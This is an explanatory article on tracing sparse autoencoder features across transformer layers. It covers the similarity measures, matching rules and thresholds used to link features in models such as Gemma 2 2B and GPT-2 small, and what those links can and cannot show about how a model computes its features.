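# Tracing sparse autoencoder features across transformer layers and what it shows about how models compute new features

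## Transformer layers and sparse autoencoder features

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers. It revises these vectors in a series of layers, then uses the result to predict the next token. Training determines what the numbers mean, and researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out those meanings. One of their standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that rebuilds a model's vector from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers call these units features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Estonia or words for panic.

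An SAE describes the vectors at a single place in a single layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, so a set of SAEs covering all of them gives 26 separate lists of features. These lists show what the vectors contain at each depth, but not how the model computes the features in one layer from those in the layer before. Since 2024 several groups have tried to connect the lists by linking similar features in neighbouring layers. A feature with a match in the previous layer seems to continue from it, while a feature without one seems to have been created by some part of the current layer. Whether these links reflect the model's actual computation is harder to establish, and depends on what happens inside a layer and on what an SAE feature is.

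### One layer, step by step

Let $x_i^{(l)}$ be the vector at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The layer contains two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and they run one after the other. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of the standard design, attention reads the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions and adds its output $a_i^{(l)}$ to the vector at $i$. The MLP then reads the sum and adds an output of its own:

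$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attn}\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$m_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, each head gives a weight to every position up to $i$, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. The block's main function is to move information between positions. In "Tallinn is the capital of", for example, a head at the last word can retrieve information from the position of "Tallinn".

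The MLP moves nothing between positions. It applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, and in the classic design that function is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \sum_u g\big(z \cdot w_u^{\text{in}}\big)\, w_u^{\text{out}}$$

Each neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the vector $z$ with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds its output weights, scaled by the result, to the MLP's output. Information from other tokens reaches the MLP only if attention has already moved it to the current token, in this layer or an earlier one. Because attention runs before the MLP, a single layer can bring in information from another token and then compute something from it, so two steps separate one layer's output from the next.

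The *residual stream* is the running vector at each position, to which every block adds its output. The term and the picture behind it come largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a channel that does no processing itself but carries information between blocks. Following the equation back to the start shows that the vector entering layer $l$ is the token's original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added since. A direction added in layer 3 is therefore still there in layer 10 unless a block in between adds something that cancels it. The paper reports hints that some neurons and heads do cancel earlier content, which would free room for new content. But content persists by default, and this is the main reason to expect features in neighbouring layers to look alike.

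The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply before each block and Gemma 2 also applies to each block's output. For any one input, this step is close to a linear map with a single scaling factor, so researchers usually fold it into the neighbouring weights. The sum is still exact as long as $a$ and $m$ are the vectors that the blocks actually add.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

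Neither the individual coordinates of these vectors nor the neurons of the MLP are good units for describing them. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to fit without changing the model's behaviour. A popular explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Researchers who use SAEs take it as a working assumption and train the SAEs to find these directions.

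An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f(x)$ lists the activations of $M$ features, $M$ is much larger than $n$, and $\sigma$ is an activation function that sets most of the list to zero. The output $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while it keeps the number of active features small. In the Gemma 2 2B residual stream $n$ is 2,304, and the smallest SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released for it have about 16,400 features; the largest have about a million.

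Every feature has two directions. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the *encoder direction*. The SAE takes the dot product of this row with $x$ and adds a bias, and the result determines whether the feature fires and how strongly. The feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the *decoder direction*, the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction when it fires. An SAE's full set of features is its *dictionary*. Lieberum and colleagues set each feature's two directions equal at the start of training, then let them change independently.

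The best direction for detecting a feature depends on which other features it has to be distinguished from, so it can differ a good deal from the feature's decoder direction. Suppose two features have decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and only the second is present, at strength 1, so that $x = (0.6, 0.8)$. An encoder that used $d_1$ to detect the first feature would give that feature an activation of 0.6 even though it is absent. The encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$ gives 0 on this input and still gives 1 when the first feature is present alone. Because encoder directions can differ from decoder directions in this way, two features with identical decoder directions may fire on different inputs.

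The choice of $\sigma$ deals with the same nuisance in another way. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and it would let the spurious 0.6 through. A bias of −0.6 would remove it, at the price of recording a genuine 1 as 0.4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this bargain with the JumpReLU function, which gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta$:

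$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A threshold of 0.7 removes the spurious value and leaves the genuine one unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly. It also means that a feature whose own value has not changed can be set to zero because the values of other features have grown.

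No SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the *reconstruction error*, and it can make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model's predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, whose baseline is the model with the whole vector set to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the vector is so damaging that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

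The error also depends on researchers' choices. At a fixed dictionary size, fewer active features generally mean a worse reconstruction. For each model, layer and site, Gemma Scope offers several SAEs at different levels of sparsity, more than 2,000 in all, and there is no special reason to treat any one of them as the list of features the model itself uses. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" and reserve "features" for the components of the model's own representations. The more common usage, in which a feature is a unit of the SAE, is convenient as long as one remembers that the model itself may not use those units.

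### Three places in a layer, one dictionary for each

Researchers usually train SAEs at three places in each layer: the residual stream after the layer, the output of the attention block and the output of the MLP. In the notation above, these are $x^{(l+1)}$, $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$. Because the model adds the two block outputs to the stream, all three vectors are in the same space, and a direction in one can be compared with a direction in another. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs are an exception. They work on the outputs of the heads before the last matrix of the block, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so their directions can't be compared directly with those of a 2,304-dimensional stream. For this reason, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs for *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025).

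The three SAEs decompose the layer's input and output and what each block adds. None of them decomposes $x^{(l)} + a^{(l)}$, the sum that the MLP takes as input, so decomposing it would require training another SAE.

Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs at all three sites leave a roughly similar share of the variance unexplained, but the residual-stream SAEs harm the model's predictions more. They conjecture that this is because a single block's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so an error in it stays small, while an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream.

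Researchers normally train each of these SAEs separately, on the activations from its own site, so the feature numbers are arbitrary. Feature 500 in layer 12 has no more to do with feature 500 in layer 13 than with any other feature there. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) traced a feature for panic through the first layers of GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer model from OpenAI. The feature was number 21891 in layer 0, 19235 in layer 1 and 20272 in layer 2. Researchers therefore have to link features across layers after training, by comparing either the features' directions or the inputs on which they fire.

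### From links to computation

Laptev and colleagues compare features' decoder directions, which requires no text. For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, they look for the most similar feature in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. They repeat this step through the model to build a *flow graph*, which they say offers "mechanistic insights into model computations". Balcells and colleagues, who linked features by how they fire over 10 million tokens of text, are more cautious and write that their graph "should primarily be considered correlational". Two features could in principle fire together through unrelated mechanisms, although they think it more plausible that the earlier feature causes the later one to fire, and they report some evidence for this.

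To get from a graph of similar features to a statement about how the model computed something, one needs four premises:

1. Features with similar directions are the same feature.
2. A feature without a match in the previous layer is new.
3. The block whose features resemble the new feature produced it.
4. The model computed the feature from its matched predecessors, the earlier features to which the links lead back.

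Because the residual stream is additive, content keeps its direction from one layer to the next unless a layer cancels it. This gives some support to the premise that features with similar decoder directions in different layers are the same feature. But comparing decoder directions only shows whether two features write similar content, and it can miss a difference in when they fire, as in the two-dimensional example.

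It is less certain that an unmatched feature is new, because matching only compares two SAE dictionaries. The earlier SAE may have left the relevant direction in its reconstruction error or spread it over several features. The direction would then already be in the residual stream, even though no single feature in the earlier dictionary matched it.

The idea that a block produced the feature has a sound calculation behind it. Take a feature with decoder direction $d$ and a particular token. The equation for the layer gives

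$$d \cdot x^{(l+1)} = d \cdot x^{(l)} + d \cdot a^{(l)} + d \cdot m^{(l)}$$

If the left side is large and the first term on the right is close to zero, attention and the MLP together supplied the difference, and we can measure how much each contributed. A flow graph built from directions alone doesn't measure these contributions. It shows that the MLP's dictionary contains a feature resembling $d$, but the MLP may have added nothing along $d$ on the token in question.

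The architecture offers hardly any support for the claim that the model computed a feature from its matched predecessors. An MLP neuron reads along $w_u^{\text{in}}$ and writes along $w_u^{\text{out}}$, which are separate weights that need not resemble each other. An MLP can therefore respond to one direction by writing a very different one, in which case a search for similar directions will miss the real input. Attention can make the input even harder to find, since it may have brought it from another token. Laptev and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their method misses some causal dependencies, and that these might include interactions between tokens in the attention block.

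## When features in two layers count as the same

To treat features with similar directions as the same feature, researchers need a measure that scores every pair of features and a rule that turns the scores into matches. Some measures compare what two features write into the residual stream, others compare the tokens on which the features fire, and one compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed. Two features can be similar on one measure and quite different on another.

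### Comparing what features write

Let $j$ be a feature of the SAE at the earlier layer and $k$ a feature of the SAE at the later layer, with decoder directions $d_j$ and $d_k$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(j,k) = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

It equals 1 when the two features write along exactly the same direction and 0 when the directions are perpendicular, whatever the strength of either feature. Laptev and colleagues take each later feature and keep the earlier feature with the highest cosine:

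$$\mathrm{match}(k) = \arg\max_j \cos(j,k)$$

Under this rule, several later features can match the same earlier feature. Other rules are stricter, and a table of invented cosines shows how much the matches depend on the rule.

| | Earlier feature 1 | Earlier feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Later feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Later feature B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The best-match rule links both A and B to feature 1. The mutual nearest neighbours rule also requires the later feature to be the earlier one's best match, so it keeps the link between A and 1 and leaves B unmatched. A one-to-one assignment that maximises total similarity links A to 2 and B to 1, even though A is closer to 1, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.10. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared SAEs trained on a model before and after some of its weights were removed, and chose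 mutual nearest neighbours as their main rule because it is the most conservative.

One-to-one assignment is the basis of SAE Match, the method that Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, proposed for linking layers. Both SAEs have the same number of features, and the method looks for the permutation $\pi$ that brings their decoder directions as close together as possible:

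$$\min_{\pi} \sum_k \left\| d_k - d_{\pi(k)} \right\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives the sum of the two vectors' squared lengths minus twice their dot product. The squared lengths add up to the same total under every permutation, so the method maximises the sum of the dot products, which a standard algorithm can do. In their experiments, Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights and the biases in the sum.

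Squared distance depends on the lengths of the vectors, and this causes a problem between layers. Residual-stream vectors in Gemma 2 2B grow longer with depth, but the decoder directions of the SAEs have similar lengths throughout. The growth appears instead in the JumpReLU thresholds $\theta$. Balagansky and colleagues therefore *fold* the thresholds into the weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = \mathrm{diag}(1/\theta)\, W_{\text{enc}}, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}}/\theta, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\, \mathrm{diag}(\theta), \quad \theta' = 1$$

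Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and its encoder gives 8. Before folding, the feature contributes $8d$, where $d$ is its decoder direction. After folding, the encoder gives 1.6, which passes the new threshold of 1, and the decoder direction is five times as long, so the contribution is still $8d$. Folding can change which features are matched, however. If the decoder directions had length 1 before folding, the assignment now maximises the sum of $\theta_j \theta_k \cos(j,k)$, so features with high thresholds get priority in the choice of partners. A rule based on cosines alone is unaffected, since folding changes only the lengths of the decoder directions.

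Balagansky and colleagues report better matches with folding. Laptev and colleagues tested folding on layers 14 and 15 of the same model and found that it hardly changed the quality of the permutation unless the matching also used the encoder bias. Folding did help when they carried activations from one layer's SAE to the next, because the two layers work at different scales.

Encoder directions are a poor basis for matching features between layers. Between layers 19 and 20, Balagansky and colleagues found that matching on the decoder alone worked as well as matching on all the weights, while matching on the encoder alone worked badly. This is probably because encoder directions depend on the rest of the dictionary, which differs from layer to layer. Encoder and decoder matches agreed better in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which compared Gemma Scope features with those of SAEs trained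 on text from a single domain. Most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, though a smaller group had different partners in the two comparisons. Having the same partner in both comparisons does not guarantee a close match, because both cosines can still be only moderate (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

### Comparing when features fire

Activation measures require running the model on text. Let $f_j(t)$ be the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, and $\bar f_j$ its average over all tokens. The Pearson correlation is

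$$r(j,k) = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_j(t) - \bar f_j\big)\big(f_k(t) - \bar f_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_j(t) - \bar f_j\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_k(t) - \bar f_k\big)^2}}$$

The correlation between two features' activations is close to 1 when they rise and fall together on the same tokens, even if one is always ten times as strong as the other.

Balcells and colleagues also use three measures that ignore strength and only count tokens. They treat a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum, because the maxima vary too widely between features for a single cut-off. With $N_j$ and $N_k$ for the number of tokens on which each feature is active, and $N_{jk}$ for the number on which both are, the measures are

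$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{N_{jk}}{N_j + N_k - N_{jk}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{N_{jk}}{N_k}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{N_{jk}}{N_j}$$

Necessity is the probability that the earlier feature is active given that the later one is, and sufficiency is the probability that the later feature is active given that the earlier one is. Suppose an earlier feature for Baltic countries is active on 100 tokens, and a later feature for Estonia is active on 40 of those tokens and no others. Necessity is 1, but sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.4. High necessity alone therefore indicates that the later feature's tokens lie within the earlier one's, which is why Balcells and colleagues also use it to look for features that combine several earlier ones. Jaccard similarity is high only if necessity and sufficiency are both high.

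All these measures need a lot of text, because SAE features fire rarely. With 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small fired together ten times or fewer. With 10 million tokens, the figure was still 86%. A pair with few joint firings can get a high correlation by chance. Balcells and colleagues checked their Pearson scores against scores from 100 million tokens and found an average difference of 0.00019. But nearly all scores are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence that the few high scores used for matching are accurate.

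### Same direction, different tokens

Two features from neighbouring layers, A and B, might have decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.99, 0.14)$, both of which mean something close to "evidence". A fires on the word in court reports and B in scientific papers, which is possible because their encoders can also respond to directions that represent the context. In a text of 1,000 tokens, A fires on three tokens with strengths 2, 3 and 1, and B fires with the same strengths on three others.

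Features C and D have decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. They fire on the same three tokens, C with strengths 2, 4 and 1, and D with strengths 1, 2 and 1.

| Measure | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.99 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.003 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0 | 1 |
| Necessity | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 1 |

Decoder matching would link A to B as one feature that continues into the next layer, although they never fire on the same token. Correlation would link C to D. That link may well reflect a real relationship, since an MLP could have read C's direction and written D's in response. But in that case D is a new feature that the model computed from C, rather than the same feature in a later layer.

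Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity place no limits on each other. They construct pairs of features with a decoder cosine of 1 that never fire together, and pairs with a cosine of 0 that always do, in representations that reconstruct the activations perfectly. For the first case, they split a single direction into one feature that fires for values up to 2 and another that fires for values above 2. The proof doesn't show how often such cases occur in trained SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more practical form of the problem. In a TopK SAE, a feature may have the right decoder direction and still almost never fire, because other features keep taking the $k$ available places. Matching by decoder direction doesn't distinguish such a feature from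 a working one.

Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares the changes in the model's output when one removes each feature's contribution. If the output responds linearly, through a matrix $J$, this measure has a simple form:

$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(J d_j, J d_k), \qquad \rho(j,k) = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\, f_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_j(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t f_k(t)^2}}$$

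where $\rho$ is a correlation without the averages subtracted. Two features can't be more alike in their effects than in their firing, but similar decoder directions don't guarantee similar effects. The directions $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. If the rest of the model responds only to the second coordinate, the two features push the output in opposite directions. The formula applies to two SAEs at the same place in a model. Features from different layers pass through different amounts of further computation on their way to the output, so each would need a matrix of its own.

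### Checking matches against descriptions

None of these scores measures whether two features mean the same thing to a person. Balagansky and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using feature descriptions written by GPT-4o. A second language model compared the descriptions of each matched pair and labelled the pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements, across 100 chains of matches through 16 layers.

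The judge was more likely to label a pair of features the same when the distance between their weights was small. It labeled hardly any matches in the first layers the same, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features may be hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things, and that the SAEs in the early layers differ a good deal in sparsity. The matched features in those layers still had some tendency to fire together, so part of the failure may lie in the descriptions. The near-zero rate there also suggests that the judge did not label pairs the same indiscriminately.

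Descriptions can hide a match or suggest a false one. Balcells and colleagues found pairs of features in GPT-2 small with correlations above 0.99 whose descriptions had nothing in common, because one of the descriptions was wrong. GPT-3.5 had described one feature as words for padding or cushioning, but the feature and its match both fired on "pad" and "pads". Broad descriptions can make different features seem to match. The instructions for the Gemma judge said to count a description of data labelling and classification as the same as one of labels and identifiers in structured formats. Two features could meet this standard but rarely fire on the same token.

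Balcells and colleagues chose their Pearson threshold by a manual binary search. Starting at 0.5, the experimenter read descriptions of random feature pairs with scores near the threshold, judged whether they meant the same thing, and moved the threshold up or down until the range was narrow. The result was about 0.95. This is a sensible way to get a working value, but it depends on one person's impressions of descriptions that were often inaccurate, and it assumes that equivalence increases steadily with the score. The value is also specific to the measure. Among their sample pairs, one with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.48 links "time and duration" to durations in various units, while one with a Pearson correlation of 0.76 links technical jargon to musical instruments and genres.

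A high Pearson threshold also favours simple features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) correlated the features of Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with those of Mamba, a model with a different architecture. The pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly features for single tokens, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark. Pairs with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two features responded to the same theme but differed in how strongly they fired on each example. A cut-off of 0.95 would discard most of these more complex pairs.

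More than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95 in Mamba, even though the two are separate networks and neither can affect the other. Two features can therefore pass Balcells and colleagues' threshold just because both respond to the same word. Within a single model, a match is more likely to mean that the later feature continues the earlier one, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer.

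### Why the studies disagree about decoder cosine

Balcells and colleagues tried matching features by decoder cosine similarity in GPT-2 small but dropped it because the early results "were not promising". They give no figures, but they note that the model may gradually change how it uses directions from layer to layer, and that the measure does not reflect what happens when the model processes text. In their work on Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues based their whole method on this measure.

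As part of their evidence, they compared layers 14 and 15. They encoded the residual stream after layer 14, passed each feature's activation to its match in layer 15, decoded the result and measured how much of the variance in the real layer-15 vectors it explained. Plain cosine matching did better than every permutation they tried. One reason may be that a permutation can use each partner only once, so some features get their second-best match, while cosine matching always picks the best. The test also favours cosine matching because matches score well when they write the right content, which is what decoder cosine compares, and because residual stream vectors in neighbouring layers are similar to begin with.

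Laptev and colleagues also conclude that cosine similarity is a good proxy for whether features fire together. They sorted features by whether their matches were active on the same token and found that the groups usually had different distributions of cosine scores, at a significance level of 0.001. This shows that the two measures are related, but with many samples even a weak relationship can be statistically significant.

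So the two groups disagree less than it seems. They used different models, SAEs and standards of success. Balcells and colleagues looked for links between features with related meanings, including links where several earlier features feed one later feature. There is no particular reason to expect decoder directions to reveal those links, but the architecture is a reason to use cosine similarity for the narrower question of whether a direction continues into the next layer.

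A more recent test by Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, fits this reading. At layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they looked for sets of three features, with one in the residual stream before the layer, one in the MLP output and one in the stream after the layer. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. When the MLP feature and the later feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more, 70.2% of the effects were strong. But in 88.0% of the 38,125 cases with a strong effect, neither the MLP feature nor the earlier residual feature had a cosine that high with the later feature. On Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, this share was 53.6%. A high cosine is therefore fairly good evidence of a connection, but a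 low one is poor evidence against it. In many of the missed cases, the later feature probably differs from its sources, so the results count more against using cosine to find causes than against using it to find the same feature in two layers.

### A best match always exists

Matching each later feature to the earlier feature with the highest similarity score always produces a match, even when all the scores are low. A full one-to-one assignment also gives every feature a partner. Under these two rules, only a threshold can leave a feature unmatched, so the threshold determines how many features count as continuing and how many as new. The rule of mutual nearest neighbours leaves some features unmatched even without a threshold, but two features can be each other's best match and still have a low score.

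A useful threshold must be higher than the cosine similarity expected by chance. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the Gemma 2 2B residual stream, $n$ is 2,304, so the standard deviation is 0.021. The best match among about 16,400 random candidates has a cosine of 0.08, roughly four standard deviations above the mean, and the best among a million has a cosine of 0.10. A threshold of 0.7 is far higher. But real features may not be spread evenly across all 2,304 dimensions. If they occupied only 100 dimensions, the best match would reach about 0.4 by chance.

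Thresholds vary widely. Laptev and colleagues set theirs separately for each layer. For one set of flow graphs, they required 0.5 for matches in the residual stream but only 0.15 for matches in the attention and MLP outputs, which is less than twice the value for random directions. In comparisons of SAEs trained from different random starting points, 0.7 is now common. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts this threshold from an earlier study and calls a feature stable only if its best match in every other SAE reaches 0.7.

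When two SAEs are trained on the same activations, any failure to match their features comes from the SAEs or the matching method, since the model hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, and the best correlations between the two sets averaged 0.81. Balcells and colleagues require 0.95 to match features between layers of GPT-2 small, a model of similar size. With a threshold that high, features can fail to match even when the model's representation is identical.

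Borobia and colleagues used a stricter rule and got a much lower match rate. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7 when the SAEs had different starting points. They trained these SAEs on activations from just 1.5 million tokens, so better-trained SAEs may agree more. Between an intact Gemma 3 1B and a lightly pruned version, 73% to 84% of features matched. They treat the gap as a sign that the features survived pruning, but those comparisons apparently used SAEs with the same starting point, which could account for much of the agreement. This doubt applies less to the Gemma Scope matches between layers. A shared starting point should have left at least some matching features in the same positions, but Balagansky and colleagues got a high error when they kept the features in their original order.

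Any threshold also reduces similarity, which is a matter of degree, to a yes or a no. Suvorikova and colleagues instead give each feature a weight, based on its average squared activation, and divide this weight among the features of the other SAE, favouring those that fire on the same tokens. In two SAEs trained on the same layer of a tiny story-writing model, they found a pair of features that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one feature's weight went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other feature's weight. The second feature therefore covers nearly everything the first does, and a good deal else. A flow graph built by searching only backwards from the later layer would record such a pair as a single link.

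## What it means for a feature to persist

A feature persists when it has a close match in the next layer, or in several layers in a row. A run of matches could mean that the model is preserving some information, which is plausible because the residual stream carries each layer's input forward. For the same reason, a match is only weak evidence about what happened inside the layer.

The blocks only add to the stream, so content along a direction passes through a layer unchanged if neither block writes along that direction. The model needs no weights to keep it there. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares a transformer organised this way to a simple program. Each layer sets some components of the stream, and every later layer can read them but none overwrites them.

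*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested persistence in trained transformers by adding a direction to the residual stream at 10% of positions, scaled to a tenth of the stream's median length, and following it through the later layers. It found that later writes to the stream obscured directions added early, and that traces of those directions appeared at positions where they had not been added. An obscured direction may still be present. Residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth, so a component of length 5 makes up a tenth of a vector of length 50 but only a twentieth of a vector of length 100. Since each block normalises the stream before reading it, a later block would receive that component at half the strength.

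### Stored or rebuilt

Suppose the residual stream enters a layer with 5 units along a feature direction $f$. Attention and the MLP could both leave this component unchanged, or attention could remove it and the MLP could add it back.

| Amount along $f$ | Neither block acts | Attention removes it, MLP rebuilds it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the layer | 5 | 5 |
| Written by attention | 0 | −5 |
| Read by the MLP | 5 | 0 |
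| Written by the MLP | 0 | +5 |
| Leaving the layer | 5 | 5 |

A feature $f$ can persist across a layer because the layer left it alone, or because the layer erased it and its MLP rebuilt it. The residual stream has the same content along $f$ before and after the layer either way. The residual-stream SAEs are applied only at these two points, so a match between their features doesn't show which happened. If the MLP rebuilt $f$, it had no $f$ in its input and must have computed it from something else, perhaps a related feature or information that attention had just brought in from another token. Exact cancellation is contrived, but a layer could easily remove part of a feature and restore it, or add a second copy to what is already there.

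To tell them apart, one has to look inside the layer. The simplest way is to compute $f \cdot a^{(l)}$ and $f \cdot m^{(l)}$ on the token in question, which gives 0 and 0 in one case and −5 and +5 in the other. Droste and colleagues use a related calculation to find the features that an MLP changes. They encode the stream after the layer twice, once as it is and once without the MLP's output:

$$\Delta z = E\big(x^{(l+1)}\big) - E\big(x^{(l+1)} - m^{(l)}\big)$$

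Here $E$ is the encoder of the SAE for the stream after the layer, and the vector in the second term is the MLP's input before normalisation. If $E$ measures the amount along $f$, the result is 5 − 5 = 0 when neither block acts and 5 − 0 = 5 when the MLP rebuilds the feature.

This calculation would reveal the rebuilding, but its result is harder to interpret than the dot products. The SAE was not trained on the MLP's input, so it may encode that input badly. A feature's encoder direction can also differ from its decoder direction, so $\Delta z$ may be large because the MLP wrote along some other direction that the encoder responds to.

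### How far the matches reach

Balagansky and colleagues matched the features of Gemma 2 2B at layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of every later layer. They had a language model judge whether the matched features were the same, and scored its answers 1 for different, 2 for maybe and 3 for the same. The average score declined gradually as the layers got further apart, and they write that similarity "remains significant for approximately five layers".

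That figure is a reading of the curves, not the result of a statistical test. An average of 2 could mean that every pair was a "maybe", or that half the pairs were the same and half had nothing in common. Layer 20 has only five later layers to compare with, so starting there can't show whether similarity lasts beyond five layers. Still, the gradual decline suggests that the model doesn't replace all its features at a single depth.

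They also compared two ways to match distant layers. To link layer 10 with layer 15, one can compare the two dictionaries directly, or follow five links through the layers between them. The second way composes the permutations $P$ for neighbouring layers:

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\, P^{(A \to B)}$$

Composed matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from direct matches over longer distances. A flow graph also joins short links end to end, so it has the same weakness.

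Some of the divergence probably comes from wrong links. If each link were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of five-link chains would have no mistake. But the first and last features in a chain can diverge even when every link is right. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Four such angles can add up to 103 degrees, so the features at the two ends of a four-link chain may be orthogonal.

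This is the worst case, in which every turn goes the same way. If each turn goes in a random direction, the cosines roughly multiply in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the cosine between the two ends of a four-link chain is about 0.66.

| Cosine of each link | Angle | Links after which the ends may be orthogonal | Cosine of the ends after four random turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 5 | 0.81 |
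| 0.90 | 26° | 4 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 2 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 2 | 0.06 |

At Laptev and colleagues' cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, a chain of two links can join features whose directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5. A claim that a feature persists through a long chain should therefore include a direct comparison of the features at its two ends, which takes a single dot product.

A feature can also drift substantially within a single link. Suppose the stream contains $s f$ before a layer and $s f'$ after it, where $f$ and $f'$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The difference between the two vectors has length $0.45s$, nearly half the length of the feature's contribution. Either the blocks wrote that difference, or the two SAEs represent the same content with slightly different directions. Two SAEs trained on identical activations often differ by more than this, so one link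 with a cosine of 0.9 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The layer-skipping test

If a layer leaves most features as they are, one should be able to skip it and use the matches instead. Balagansky and colleagues tried this. They carried the feature activations of the stream $x^{(t)}$ over to the next layer's dictionary, as Laptev and colleagues did between layers 14 and 15:

$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}\, P\, f^{(t)}\big(x^{(t)}\big) + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}$$

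They then fed $\hat{x}^{(t+1)}$ to the rest of the model in place of the real stream, skipping the layer in between. They tested this on web text, Wikipedia articles and code. From layer 10 on, the model's predictions became only slightly worse, and they concluded that the matched features share similar meanings.

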